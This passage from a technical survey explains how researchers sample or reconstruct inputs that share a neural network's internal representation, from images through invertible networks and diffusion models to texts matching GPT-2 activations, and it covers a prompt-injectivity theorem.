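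One advantage of a density model over fixed bins is that it can adjust to the scale of a representation. Multiplying every number in the representation by 100 changes which bins the values fall into, even though the information is the same. PixelCNN++ first applies to the representation a learned matrix that can undo the scaling.

One of two ways to make the true quantity finite and changeable is to add random noise to the network's units. Goldfeld and colleagues did this during both training and use, so that very close representations became truly indistinguishable. An MNIST classifier made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5. The amount of noise a classifier can withstand is therefore a less arbitrary choice of tolerance. With noise, information fell during training in some cases but not all. Whenever it changed, it tracked how tightly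 the representations of inputs clustered, and Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

The other way is to use units that can only output 0 or 1, as Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, did in 375 small networks. The information in a layer is then just the entropy of its on-off patterns, which anyone can estimate by counting them. Counting works only for narrow layers. With 10,000 test pictures it is reliable up to about ten units, and beyond that nearly every picture has a pattern of its own and the estimate settles at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the truth. (The first objection to any such figure should be to ask how close it is to this ceiling.)

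Within the reliable range, the network in most experiments ended with at least 25% less information about the input than it had at its peak. In one MNIST network the final value was only slightly above log₂ 10, which suggests that the representation had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. Compression therefore does occur in some networks, but in the plotted runs the information peaked in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. Whether more compressed networks did better on new data depended on the task, the architecture and the regularisation.

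### Usable information

One can also keep the network and change the measure of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains all the information in the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it contains practically none for a reader who can't break the code.

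For predicting x from h, the definitions are

$$H_V(x \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](x)\right], \qquad I_V(h \to x) = H_V(x) - H_V(x \mid h)$$

f[h](x) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to x after receiving h, and "inf" means the lowest loss that predictors in V can approach. H_V(x) is the lowest such loss when the predictors do not receive h. The set V must allow a predictor to ignore h, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only Gaussians of fixed variance whose mean is a linear function of h, it is the variance that linear regression can explain.

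This definition includes the density model's limitations in what is measured. The loss that Nash and colleagues report is an estimate of H_V(x|h), where V is the set of PixelCNN++ models. The injectivity objection no longer applies, because the claim is only that these models can't use the lost information, which may still be present in h. Darlow and Storkey had already described their estimates as measuring usable information, meaning what PixelCNN++ can recover.

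Mutual information can only fall or stay level from one layer to the next, but usable information can rise, just as decrypting a message makes it readable. Suppose V can detect only differences of 0.1 or more, so it gets 2 bits from h = x1 + 0.01x2. If the next layer separates the two pixels and outputs each at full size, V gets 4 bits from that layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (a 2026 paper on comparing representations) notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information and low usable information.

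Nash and colleagues found that pixels became easier and then harder for PixelCNN++ to predict from each layer during training. That is a real change in the representation, but it is not evidence that the network has forgotten anything. Comparisons require the same predictor family V throughout, including the same dropout rate, and enough training to come near the best predictor in V. This can fail, as it did for the class label in the PixelCNN++ experiment, where the measured usable information was about −60 bits even though it can't be negative in theory.

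Recent work uses simpler predictors for this reason. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear decoder to recover from the layer's output the small patches that its filters read, not the whole photograph. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on new pictures. They describe this measure as closer to usable information than to Shannon information. The best linear decoder can be computed exactly, so imperfect training can't distort the score. Because the patches come from the layer's own input, any loss belongs to that layer, not earlier ones.

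Among layers with filters larger than a single position, the score started near 1.0, and in seven of the nine networks it fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. The number of independent directions in which the input patches varied, relative to the number of outputs available to represent them, predicted the score more consistently than depth did. In ResNet50, layers that expand their input into more channels scored close to 1 at every depth. Larger decoders recovered more from the layers with a real bottleneck, so the scores are lower bounds.

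To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and measured again on the same patches. The difference between trained and random layers varied from one network to another. To find out why, they copied individual properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the singular vectors, which are the input directions the weights respond to and the output directions they map those to, raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which set how strongly each direction counts, tended to lower the score, as did matching how often each unit was active. Training therefore seems to make a layer's input easier to recover by changing the singular vectors, and harder to recover by changing the singular values and how often units are active, which would explain why the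 net effect differs between architectures.

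## Sampling images that share a representation with invertible networks and diffusion models

PixelCNN++ can draw many pictures for one representation, but it generates them pixel by pixel, and Nash and colleagues used it only on pictures of up to 40 by 40 pixels. Two later methods produce much larger photographs. Rombach and colleagues sample a short code and decode it into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) uses a diffusion model to sample pictures of up to 256 by 256 pixels directly. Both groups take whatever stays constant across a representation's samples as encoded in the representation, and whatever varies as omitted from it.

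### A code for what the classifier discards

Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder on ordinary photographs. Its encoder E compresses a picture x into a code u of 128 numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into a picture. This training doesn't involve the classifier, so the same autoencoder can be used with any layer of any classifier trained on similar pictures.

The next step is to find which codes go with a given representation h. A second network, t, takes u and h and returns another 128 numbers, v = t(u|h). Training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian (independent values with mean 0 and variance 1) whatever h is. If this succeeds, v shares no information with h, so it describes only what the classifier discarded. The network t is also invertible, so it can run backwards and recover u exactly from v and h.

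Invertibility makes it possible to calculate the probability density of a code from the density of v, using the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(u \mid h) = p(v) \left| \det \frac{\partial t(u \mid h)}{\partial u} \right|, \qquad v = t(u \mid h)$$

The determinant is the factor by which t enlarges a small region around u. If t doubles the region's volume, the same probability occupies half as much space around u as around v, so the density at u is twice the density at v.

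Training minimises −log p(u|h) over the training photographs. For one photograph, leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert t(u \mid h) \rVert^2 - \log \left| \det \frac{\partial t(u \mid h)}{\partial u} \right|$$

Minimizing the first term alone would make the network map every code to v = 0. The second term prevents this because such a mapping has a determinant of zero, which makes the term infinite.

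To see what the network learns, suppose the code u is a single number and t subtracts a predicted mean m(h) and divides by a predicted spread s(h), so that v = (u − m)/s. The loss becomes (u − m)²/2s² + log s, which is lowest when m and s are the true mean and standard deviation of the codes that go with h. Running the network backwards gives u = m + sv. The spread s is close to zero if the layer determines u, so every v gives nearly the same code, and is as large as the spread of codes over all photographs if the layer has discarded u.

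The real network stacks 20 blocks that do something similar. Each block splits its input into halves u₁ and u₂ and changes each half by an amount that depends on the other half and on h:

$$u_1' = u_1 \cdot a_1(u_2, h) + b_1(u_2, h), \qquad u_2' = u_2 \cdot a_2(u_1', h) + b_2(u_1', h)$$

The scales a and the shifts b come from ordinary small networks. To undo the block, the computer recalculates a₂ and b₂ from u₁′, solves for u₂, and then does the same for u₁, so it never has to invert the small networks. The block's determinant is the product of all the scales.

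To sample, Rombach and colleagues run the classifier on a photograph and store h, draw v from the Gaussian, run t backwards to compute u, and decode u into the picture D(u). Each new v gives another picture for the same h, without a search.

The method has two built-in limits. First, v has 128 numbers, as many as the code, so the network does not split the code into a part for h and a part for v. Instead, it maps a Gaussian distribution onto the region of codes that fit h. It can make the resulting distribution very thin but cannot cut it off sharply, so samples can lie close to the preimage without being in it. Second, the autoencoder reduces the 49,152 colour values of a picture this size to 128 numbers. Early layers of a classifier preserve far more detail than that, which the samples cannot show.

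### Realistic pictures from every layer

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples from AlexNet with reconstructions from the 2016 decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox. They rebuilt that decoder with their own decoder architecture and retrained it on the same animal photographs. The table gives the FID scores (lower is better).

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 (logits) | Softmax probabilities |
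|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| 2016 decoder | 25.2 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 36.1 | 352.6 |

The older decoder does almost as well down to FC6, but it does worse at the logits and its performance drops sharply at the probabilities. This drop probably occurs because most of the 1,000 probabilities are tiny, which makes them hard for a decoder to learn from. Missing information can't explain it, because softmax removes only a constant shared by all the logits.

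However, FID measures how realistic the samples are, not how faithful they are to the representation. The invertible network's scores hardly change with depth because the same decoder generates every image from codes like those it learned to decode. A sampler that ignored h and picked codes at random could score about as well. Since the comparison uses only FID, it supports the claim that the samples look natural at every depth but doesn't show how closely they match AlexNet's internal state.

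### Faces, digits and a Siamese cat

FaceNet is a face-recognition network that gives photographs of the same person similar representations. For 100 pictures, Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples at each of several layers and measured how much the samples differed. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth. The pose of the head varied more at deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that has to recognise people from any angle. But when the person in the original wore glasses, they remained visible in the average of the samples even at the last layer.

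The decoder's prior probably did not add the glasses, since most of the celebrity photographs it was trained on show none. A separate test supports the finding without relying on samples. Using labelled pairs of pictures, Rombach and colleagues trained another invertible network to translate codes into factors such as hair colour, age, smile, gender and glasses. They replaced one factor at a time with another person's, decoded the result and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. It changed most for gender and glasses, and they suggest that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put glasses on. Neither test counted recognition errors, though, and the swaps sometimes altered other features, as when changing the gender factor also changed hair length.

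To see how the representation changes during training, they trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on handwritten digits with random colours for the digit and the background. After 4,000 updates, the representation near the end of the network explained 38.4% of the variance in background colour but only 2.6% of the variance in the digit. After 36,000 updates, the figures were 2.8% and 36.1%. Samples from the early stage kept the background and changed the digit, and samples from the late stage did the reverse. SqueezeNet could have kept the colours in its representation and ignored them in its final step, but it removed them earlier, or at least made them unusable to the sampler.

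The same tools can show what an adversarial attack does to a representation. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat, almost invisibly, so that ResNet-101 labelled it a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph and its representation h, then replaced h with the attacked representation h* and decoded:

$$v = t(E(x) \mid h), \qquad x^* = D\left(t^{-1}(v \mid h^*)\right)$$

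With the original h, this procedure returns exactly the autoencoder's copy of the photograph, so every difference in x* comes from the change in the representation. At deeper layers, the pictures looked less like the cat and more like the lion. This shift was strongest where the representation left most of the code's variance to v. Rombach and colleagues take this as evidence that invariance makes a network vulnerable, but one example can't establish that. Attacked representations are also unlike those that t learned from, so the pictures may exaggerate or understate the shift.

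In a further experiment, they replaced the autoencoder's decoder with BigGAN and sampled from the layer before the logits in two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and the other trained on pictures with repainted textures. Samples from the normally trained network showed the right kind of object even when the input was only patches of texture, while samples from the other network did so only when the input included the object's shape. This agrees with earlier evidence that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely on texture. But BigGAN's code includes a class, and BigGAN draws a complete animal whenever that class is an animal. The whole animals in the samples therefore show which class the network inferred from the texture, but little about what else the layer contained.

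### A diffusion model that receives the representation

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. For training, one mixes a photograph x with random noise ε in proportions set by a number ᾱ, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E} \left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h) \right\rVert^2$$

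The network ε_θ receives the noisy picture, the step and the representation h, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

Each prediction is an average over all the images that could lie behind the noise, for the same reason that a squared-error decoder returns an average. The final image is still sharp because the sampler moves only a short way toward each prediction, and fewer candidates remain to average over as the image takes shape. At the start, noise hides nearly everything, so the sampler relies almost entirely on h. Later, the partly formed image supplies most of the detail.

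Bordes and colleagues call their version a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM). The representation is usually the 2,048 numbers a ResNet-50 produces by averaging its last feature map over all positions. A learned layer reduces these to 512 numbers, which each block of the diffusion network uses to set the scale and shift of its feature maps, much as the BigGAN-style generator did with logits. Adding h to the signal that encodes the step number worked equally well. Training uses no labels, and each kind of representation needs its own diffusion model.

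To check the samples, they ran them back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by their distance from each sample's representation. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was the nearest. The mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR, all trained without labels, but 5.65 for a network trained to classify. They attribute the difference to the classifier's training, which teaches it to put all pictures of a class close together, so a small error is enough to change which photograph is nearest.

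### Backbones, projector heads and supervised networks

Self-supervised methods such as DINO and SimCLR alter each photograph at random, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey, and train a network to give the altered versions similar outputs. During training, a small network called the projector head sits on top of the main network, or backbone, and only the head's outputs have to be similar. Researchers then discard the head, because a simple classifier is about ten percentage points more accurate on the backbone's features than on the head's. Many people had nevertheless assumed that the backbone was invariant to the alterations.

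The samples of Bordes and colleagues contradict that assumption. Samples from a backbone's representation closely resembled the original, down to the animal's size and pose. Samples from a projector head varied much more and sometimes crossed into another class. The researchers also zoomed, shifted, greyed and recoloured a photograph before encoding it. Samples from the DINO and SimCLR backbones followed the changes in scale and colour, including the change to grey, while those from the heads mostly lost the greyness and the background colour. Barlow Twins was a partial exception because samples from its head differed little from the backbone's except under colour shifts. Its head outputs 8,192 numbers and DINO's only 256, so output size may account for some of the contrast.

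The backbones seemed insensitive to vertical shifts, but the networks may not have learned this, because averaging over all positions already removes most information about location.

Supervised networks constrained the samples less than self-supervised ones and seemed to ignore the background. They were also easier to fool. A faint attack on a supervised network changed the samples from a dog to a lion, whereas with self-supervised networks the samples remained dogs until the attack was visible in the input image. These results fit the earlier cat experiment.

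Samples can also help diagnose a failed training run. Bordes and colleagues trained a self-supervised network called VICReg with cropping as the only alteration to its training pictures. A simple classifier on its features reached 95% accuracy on the training pictures but about 20% on new ones. Samples for a photograph of a guitar matched its colours but not its shape, which suggests that the network had met the training objective by matching colours and textures. Even with the usual alterations, VICReg learned colour first. After one pass through the data, samples for a parrot showed vehicles in the parrot's colours, and after five passes shapes were better defined.

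### When constancy and variation mislead

The reading rule assumes that the sampler returns the right pictures in the right proportions. Suppose the representation of the two-pixel picture is its total brightness, which equals 3. A sampler that ignored h would return all 16 pictures. Because their totals vary, the rule would lead us to conclude that the representation omits the total, which is the only thing it contains. A sampler that had collapsed to a few outputs would cause the opposite error, making the representation seem to fix more than it does, as the two-pixel search did.

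A re-encoding check catches the first fault, because most of the pictures have the wrong total, but not the second.

Bordes and colleagues encountered the first fault in practice. They used a DINO network trained on ImageNet to encode street-scene masks, in which each kind of object has one flat colour. An RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs could not reproduce the masks, but a second RCDM, trained on masks but using the same DINO network, reproduced them almost exactly. DINO's representation had therefore kept the relevant information, although the first RCDM's failure had suggested it was lost.

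Changing the input, as in the recolouring tests of decoders, gives some protection against the second fault, because a change that reliably appears in the samples must have passed through h. Tests with altered photographs are therefore stronger evidence than a row of similar samples. Inferring that h lacks a feature is always less secure, because a feature that varies across samples may be present in h but unused by the sampler.

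The more likely fault depends on how the model was trained. Like PixelCNN++, the invertible network minimises a negative log-probability, so it should tend to produce too much variety and make a classifier look more invariant than it is. Diffusion models can lose variety when a user increases guidance, a setting that favours images typical of a text prompt.

### Guiding a diffusion model by the encoder's own error

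RCDM has no step that compares a sample's representation with the target. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, put that comparison inside the sampling loop. They take Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that removes noise from a compressed picture z, and leave its weights unchanged. At each step, they estimate the finished picture from the noisy one, decode it, run the encoder f on it and correct the noise prediction by the gradient of the error:

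$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w \, \nabla_{z_t} \left\lVert f(D(\hat z_0)) - h \right\rVert^2$$

Removing the corrected noise ε′ moves the picture towards one that looks natural and has the target representation. One pass is not enough, so the method puts the noise back and repeats each step. It repeats each of the first five steps, which settle the layout, 1,000 times, and each of the others eight times. It then keeps the picture with the smallest error from the whole run. The method needs no training for a new encoder, but it needs the encoder's gradients, and each picture takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

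For 200 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, the mean squared distance between the samples' representations and their targets was 8.6. RCDM's samples averaged 277.2, which is further from the targets than the most similar real photographs in the datasets, which averaged 70.7. This need not contradict the earlier ranks, because a sample can lie far from every photograph in the validation set and still have the original among its nearest neighbours. A good rank is therefore weak evidence of a close match, at least for supervised networks.

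The guided method is in effect the pixel search of 2014 with a much better prior, and it shares some of that method's weaknesses. It minimises the same error that the re-encoding check measures, so a small error is expected, and a close match may result from quirks of the encoder. Three graduate students who rated the results could recognise the main objects in most pictures, but their most common verdict was "major unrealism", and they marked 17.1% of the ResNet-50 results as unrecognisable. When the encoder was CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, one picture of a wolf had broken anatomy and one meant to show a grey fox no longer showed a fox, although both closely matched their target representations.

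Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's representation depends little on anatomy. The deformed wolf shows that CLIP gives it nearly the same representation as a normal wolf. It doesn't show that such pictures are likely given that representation, because the method searches for a match rather than sampling from p(x|h). The reading rule therefore applies only in part. Differences between two close matches reveal a real invariance, but features they share may be just what the search finds first.

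Close matching is more useful for finding target representations that no picture has. CLIP places pictures and captions in a common space, and Shirahama and colleagues tried to decode the representations of 100 captions into pictures of the scenes they describe. The resulting pictures looked nothing like the scenes. The mean squared distance to the target stayed at 66.3, against less than 0.1 for targets taken from photographs. Rescaling the captions' representations to the typical length of a picture's reduced it only to 2.5. They conclude that there are no real images near the captions in this space. If so, no natural picture has the same representation as one of these captions. The failure could instead come from Stable Diffusion, but it produced reasonable pictures when they shortened or lengthened a photograph's representation by 20%.

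### When a matching label proves little

*FeatInv* steers a frozen diffusion model with a ControlNet, a trained add-on network whose outputs are added to the diffusion model's own at many layers. The ControlNet takes the classifier's last feature map before averaging, so its input retains the spatial layout. For ResNet-50, this map has 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions. The text prompt is always the same and specifies only a high-quality image.

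The classifier gave the samples the right labels far more often than the samples matched the features. As a baseline for the labels, the paper's appendix includes a test in which the diffusion model received a prompt naming the class instead of the features. The table shows how often the expected class was among the classifier's top five predictions, with the rate for the top prediction alone in brackets. The expected class is the classifier's prediction for the original photograph when the model received features, and the class named in the prompt when it received a prompt.

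| Classifier | Class name only | Averaged features | Full feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% (68%) | 47% (22%) | 87% (63%) |
| ConvNeXt | 92% (71%) | 42% (18%) | 94% (76%) |
| SwinV2 | 93% (72%) | 47% (23%) | 95% (81%) |

Pictures made from a class name get the expected label about as often as pictures made from a complete feature map, and for ResNet-50 slightly more often. A matching label is therefore not evidence that a picture reflects a classifier's internal state in any detail. A comparison between networks also supports this. SwinV2 gave the expected label to 65% of the pictures made from ResNet-50's features, and ResNet-50 gave it to 63%. The researchers reasonably count this as robustness, but it also means that the label test hardly depends on which network's features produced the picture.

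The cosine similarities show a clearer difference. They are 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt with the full map, against 0.09 and 0.18 with averaged features. The researchers conclude that averaged features are too coarse for many purposes. The other experiments suggest that the add-on network is partly responsible for the poor results. RCDM and the guided method both used averaged ResNet-50 features, and their pictures often closely resembled the original. *FeatInv* copies the averaged vector to every position of a frozen model. The model then produced natural pictures only when the guidance towards its text prompt was more than four times as strong, so variation in those samples is poor evidence about the classifier.

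Perera and colleagues retrained *FeatInv* and several other methods under the same conditions on five networks. *FeatInv* scored best on all five for MUSIQ, which measures image quality without comparing the image to the original. But its re-encoded features were further from the target than those of the two best methods on every network.

Their own method uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction from a starting point to a finished picture. It predicts from the features an average picture and how uncertain each part of it is, then draws its starting point from that prediction rather than from pure noise. Its pictures were the most realistic on all five networks, as measured by FID. On Swin, a classifier, its FID was 3.88, against 5.80 for FIA-Flow, a competing one-step method. FIA-Flow's pictures matched Swin's features slightly better, with a cosine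 distance of 0.567 against 0.591, but it returns only one picture per representation, so it can't show which details the representation doesn't determine.

### Going back through the encoder in stages

All these methods generate a picture directly from one layer. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead reverses the encoder in stages. Its system, RevFlow, randomly samples deep features given a class label, then shallow features given the deep ones, and finally uses an ordinary decoder to produce one picture. The deep and shallow features come from the last and eighth layers of a frozen 24-layer DINOv3 encoder.

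The method is meant to generate images, but the measurements also show what the encoder discards. A linear prediction from the last layer recovers 57.4% of the variance in the eighth layer's features, compared with 4.2% from the class label alone. The last layer therefore retains much about the particular image, and the second step has to generate less than half of the variance. Generating the shallow features directly from the label, without the deep ones, worsened the FID from 1.96 to 15.94.

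A decoder given the real features of the eighth layer reproduced photographs with a signal-to-noise score of 30.25 decibels, compared with 19.87 for a decoder of the same size given features from the last layer. An older system that decodes only final-layer features turned a grey Christmas hat red, presumably because most Christmas hats are red. RevFlow's decoder kept the hat grey because it uses a layer that still contains the colour information.

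These decibel scores test only the last step, from real shallow features to pixels, and FID tests only realism. Neither measures whether the sampled shallow features are faithful to the deep features they came from. Anyone using RevFlow to explain an encoder could check this by starting the second step from a real photograph's deep features, decoding several samples, and running the encoder on them again. If the samples' last-layer features nearly matched the photograph's, the differences between the samples would show what the encoder discards between its eighth layer and its last.

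## Sampling the texts that produce an activation in a language model

A language model is also a classifier because it reads a sequence of tokens and computes one logit for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which compute a vector for each position in the text at every layer. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions into the current one, and small networks called MLPs then process each position separately. In *InversionView*, Huang and colleagues take one of these vectors, which they call an activation, and sample other texts that produce nearly the same activation. If all those texts have John as their subject and differ in everything else, the activation encodes that the subject is John.

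### Proposing texts and checking them

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose candidates. They run many texts through the language model and store activations from the components they want to study. The decoder is a transformer and, like PixelCNN++, a density model. It receives one activation and a label for the component that produced it, and learns to generate the original text token by token.

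A decoder trained this way favours texts very close to the original. To reach the rest of the preimage, Huang and colleagues raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the decoder's probabilities, and sometimes add noise to the activation. The samples therefore no longer follow p(x|h), so how often a text appears among them is a poor guide to its probability given h.

They then run every proposed text through the language model and measure the distance D between its activation and the target. The matching position may have moved, so they usually compare every position in the text and keep the closest. Texts within the tolerance ε belong to the preimage. For the image samplers, this re-encoding check was a test of quality after sampling, whereas here it determines which texts are kept. A weak decoder therefore wastes samples but can't put a wrong text into the preimage.

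A weak decoder can still miss texts that belong in the preimage. Huang and colleagues tested this on a model that adds three-digit numbers, where they could list all 810,000 possible problems. For eight activations, they computed the probability the decoder gave to every problem, and no problem in the preimage had an unusually low probability. Nobody can list all ordinary sentences, so for other tasks they suggest writing counterexamples to a proposed interpretation and checking that they fall outside the preimage.

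### What the tolerance and the distance change

The table shows how ε affects the texts sampled for the output of one attention head in the addition model, at the equals sign in 550+737. The distance is the straight-line distance divided by the length of the target vector.

| Distance | Sampled problems | Shared by all samples up to this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 539+709, 560+794 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 |
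| 0.009 | 710+571, 729+552 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 7 |
| 0.073–0.146 | 570+691, 805+507 | At least one number starts with 5 |

Huang and colleagues argue that different tolerances give the same interpretation at different levels of detail. This must be true in one respect, because raising the tolerance only adds texts to the preimage, so its members can only have less in common. But the tolerance still determines whether a researcher reports that this head keeps the order of the two numbers.

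The distance measure matters more in larger models. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has activations of 768 numbers, compared with 32 in the addition model. With straight-line distance and a tolerance of 0.1, one of its preimages contained no samples. Huang and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and kept the tolerance at 0.1. Keeping straight-line distance and raising the tolerance to 0.4 led to the same interpretation.

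### How a small model counts letters

The first of the four case studies examines a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model receives texts such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to count how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar, which is 8 in this example. It is right 99.53% of the time.

Take the text "muaummmm|m:", whose answer is 5, and the output of the second layer's attention head at the colon. These are some of the texts the decoder proposed:

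| Distance | Letters before the bar | Letter to count | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | tmtqmmmm | m | 5 |
| 0.015 | pttptptptpppsp | t | 5 |
| 0.037 | httzhzhhzhzzz | h | 5 |
| 0.041 | zgzgzggzzgz | g | 5 |
| 0.124 | agogogggg | g | 6 |
| 0.307 | argaaaggarra | r | 3 |

Every sample within the tolerance of 0.1 has a count of 5, but the letter varies freely. By this stage, the activation encodes the count but little about the letter. Some information about the letter remains, since it is either m or t in every sample closer than about 0.035.

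An earlier activation, at the letter after the bar, encodes both the letter and its count. The first layer's MLP makes the count more distinct there. For a text with seven a's, the nearest sample with a count of eight was 0.065 away before the MLP and 0.158 away after it.

These preimages and the attention patterns suggest an algorithm. In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences and collects a rough count, which the MLP makes more precise. In the second layer, the colon attends to that letter and copies the count but not the letter's identity, which isn't needed for the answer.

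To test this, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. They changed one letter before the bar so that the correct count changed, and ran the model on both texts. They then patched activations from the second run into the first, one after another, and measured how far the logits moved from the old count towards the new one. Patching the first-layer head at the letter after the bar produced the whole change, and then patching the second-layer head at the colon added almost nothing. When they patched the colon first, that produced the whole change, and patching the letter added nothing. The precise count therefore travels from the letter after the bar to the colon, as the preimages suggested.

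The requested letter is the same in both texts, so only the distances support the claim that the letter's identity is dropped at the colon. The texts also have the same length, so the test couldn't show whether the model uses position. When Huang and colleagues patched from random texts instead, they found that it does, because longer texts tend to have higher counts. There was already some sign of this in the preimages, whose members were often about as long as the original.

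### From addition to GPT-2

The other three case studies use another small model and then two versions of GPT-2. The last column gives the share of the decoder's samples that fell in the preimage at the end of its training.

| Task | Model studied | Decoder | Share in preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Two layers | Two layers | 67.7% |
| Three-digit addition | Two layers | Two layers | 88.6% |
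| Naming the recipient | GPT-2 small | Two layers | 58.0% |
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | 36.0% |

The addition model is right 98.01% of the time, and the preimages explain its errors. When it predicts the first digit of the answer, three first-layer heads supply the hundreds digits and a fourth supplies the tens digits, which determine whether to carry a one. The heads do not reliably supply the ones digits, which matter only when the tens digits add up to 9. In 345+157, for example, a carry from the ones passes through the tens and changes the first digit from 4 to 5. Every mistake Huang and colleagues found was on a problem of this kind, where the model's accuracy was only about 80%. A tenth of all pairs of tens digits add up to 9, so a 20% error rate on these problems accounts for nearly all of the model's 2% error rate. This is strong evidence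 for this interpretation of the preimages, because the errors could easily have fallen on other problems.

The third study uses sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them, named a second time, gives something to the other. GPT-2 small has to predict the other person's name. Wang and colleagues had already used a series of specially designed interventions to work out what 26 attention heads do in this task. Huang and colleagues interpreted the same heads from their preimages and disagreed about only three. For two of these, Wang and colleagues had supposed that the head copied the position of a repeated name, but the preimages showed the name itself.

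The third disagreement shows that the method can miss a feature in an activation when every candidate text shares that feature. One head's output seemed to contain almost no information. But the decoder had learned only from sentences of this pattern, and Huang and colleagues point out that the head may detect the pattern. If it does, the samples wouldn't reveal it, because every text the decoder can propose has the pattern.

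For GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues examined 25 heads in the upper half of the network while it completed factual statements. Some heads encoded the relation, such as "developed by", and others encoded a property of the subject, such as a connection with the Czech Republic. One preimage seemed to mean "Canada-related". It contained York University, which is in Toronto, and excluded the University of York, which is in England. But it also contained "U of York", which revealed an error in what the model had learned. When the researchers gave the model the prompt "U of York is located in", the most likely continuations included Toronto and Canada, while for "University of York" they included Yorkshire and England.

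The readings for GPT-2 XL are less certain than those for the small models. The decoder often produced few texts within a distance of 0.1, so Huang and colleagues raised the tolerance to 0.25. They note that close neighbours may not exist, or the decoder may have failed to find them. Shu uses no text decoder and instead traces a chosen activation in GPT-2 small back to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The result shows how strongly each position is involved, but does not provide another text to read or run through the model.

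### One prompt for every state

By the exact definition, the preimage of a language model's state is a single prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. To state their theorem precisely, let r(s; θ) be the state at the last token of the prompt s, and let θ_T be the weights after T training steps. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

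The theorem requires each position to attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the vocabulary and maximum length to be finite. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its value exactly. Common smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU are real-analytic, but the rectifier is not, because it has a sharp corner.

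The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. A gradient step can stretch and bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, except at points that themselves form a set with no volume, so training has zero probability of reaching such weights too. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

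The theorem assumes real numbers, but computers store weights and activations with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes when extending the theorem to the model's output probabilities. In practice, the two closest last-layer states among 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.620 apart, far above the 0.000001 cutoff Nikolaou and colleagues used for a collision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

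### Recovering the prompt exactly

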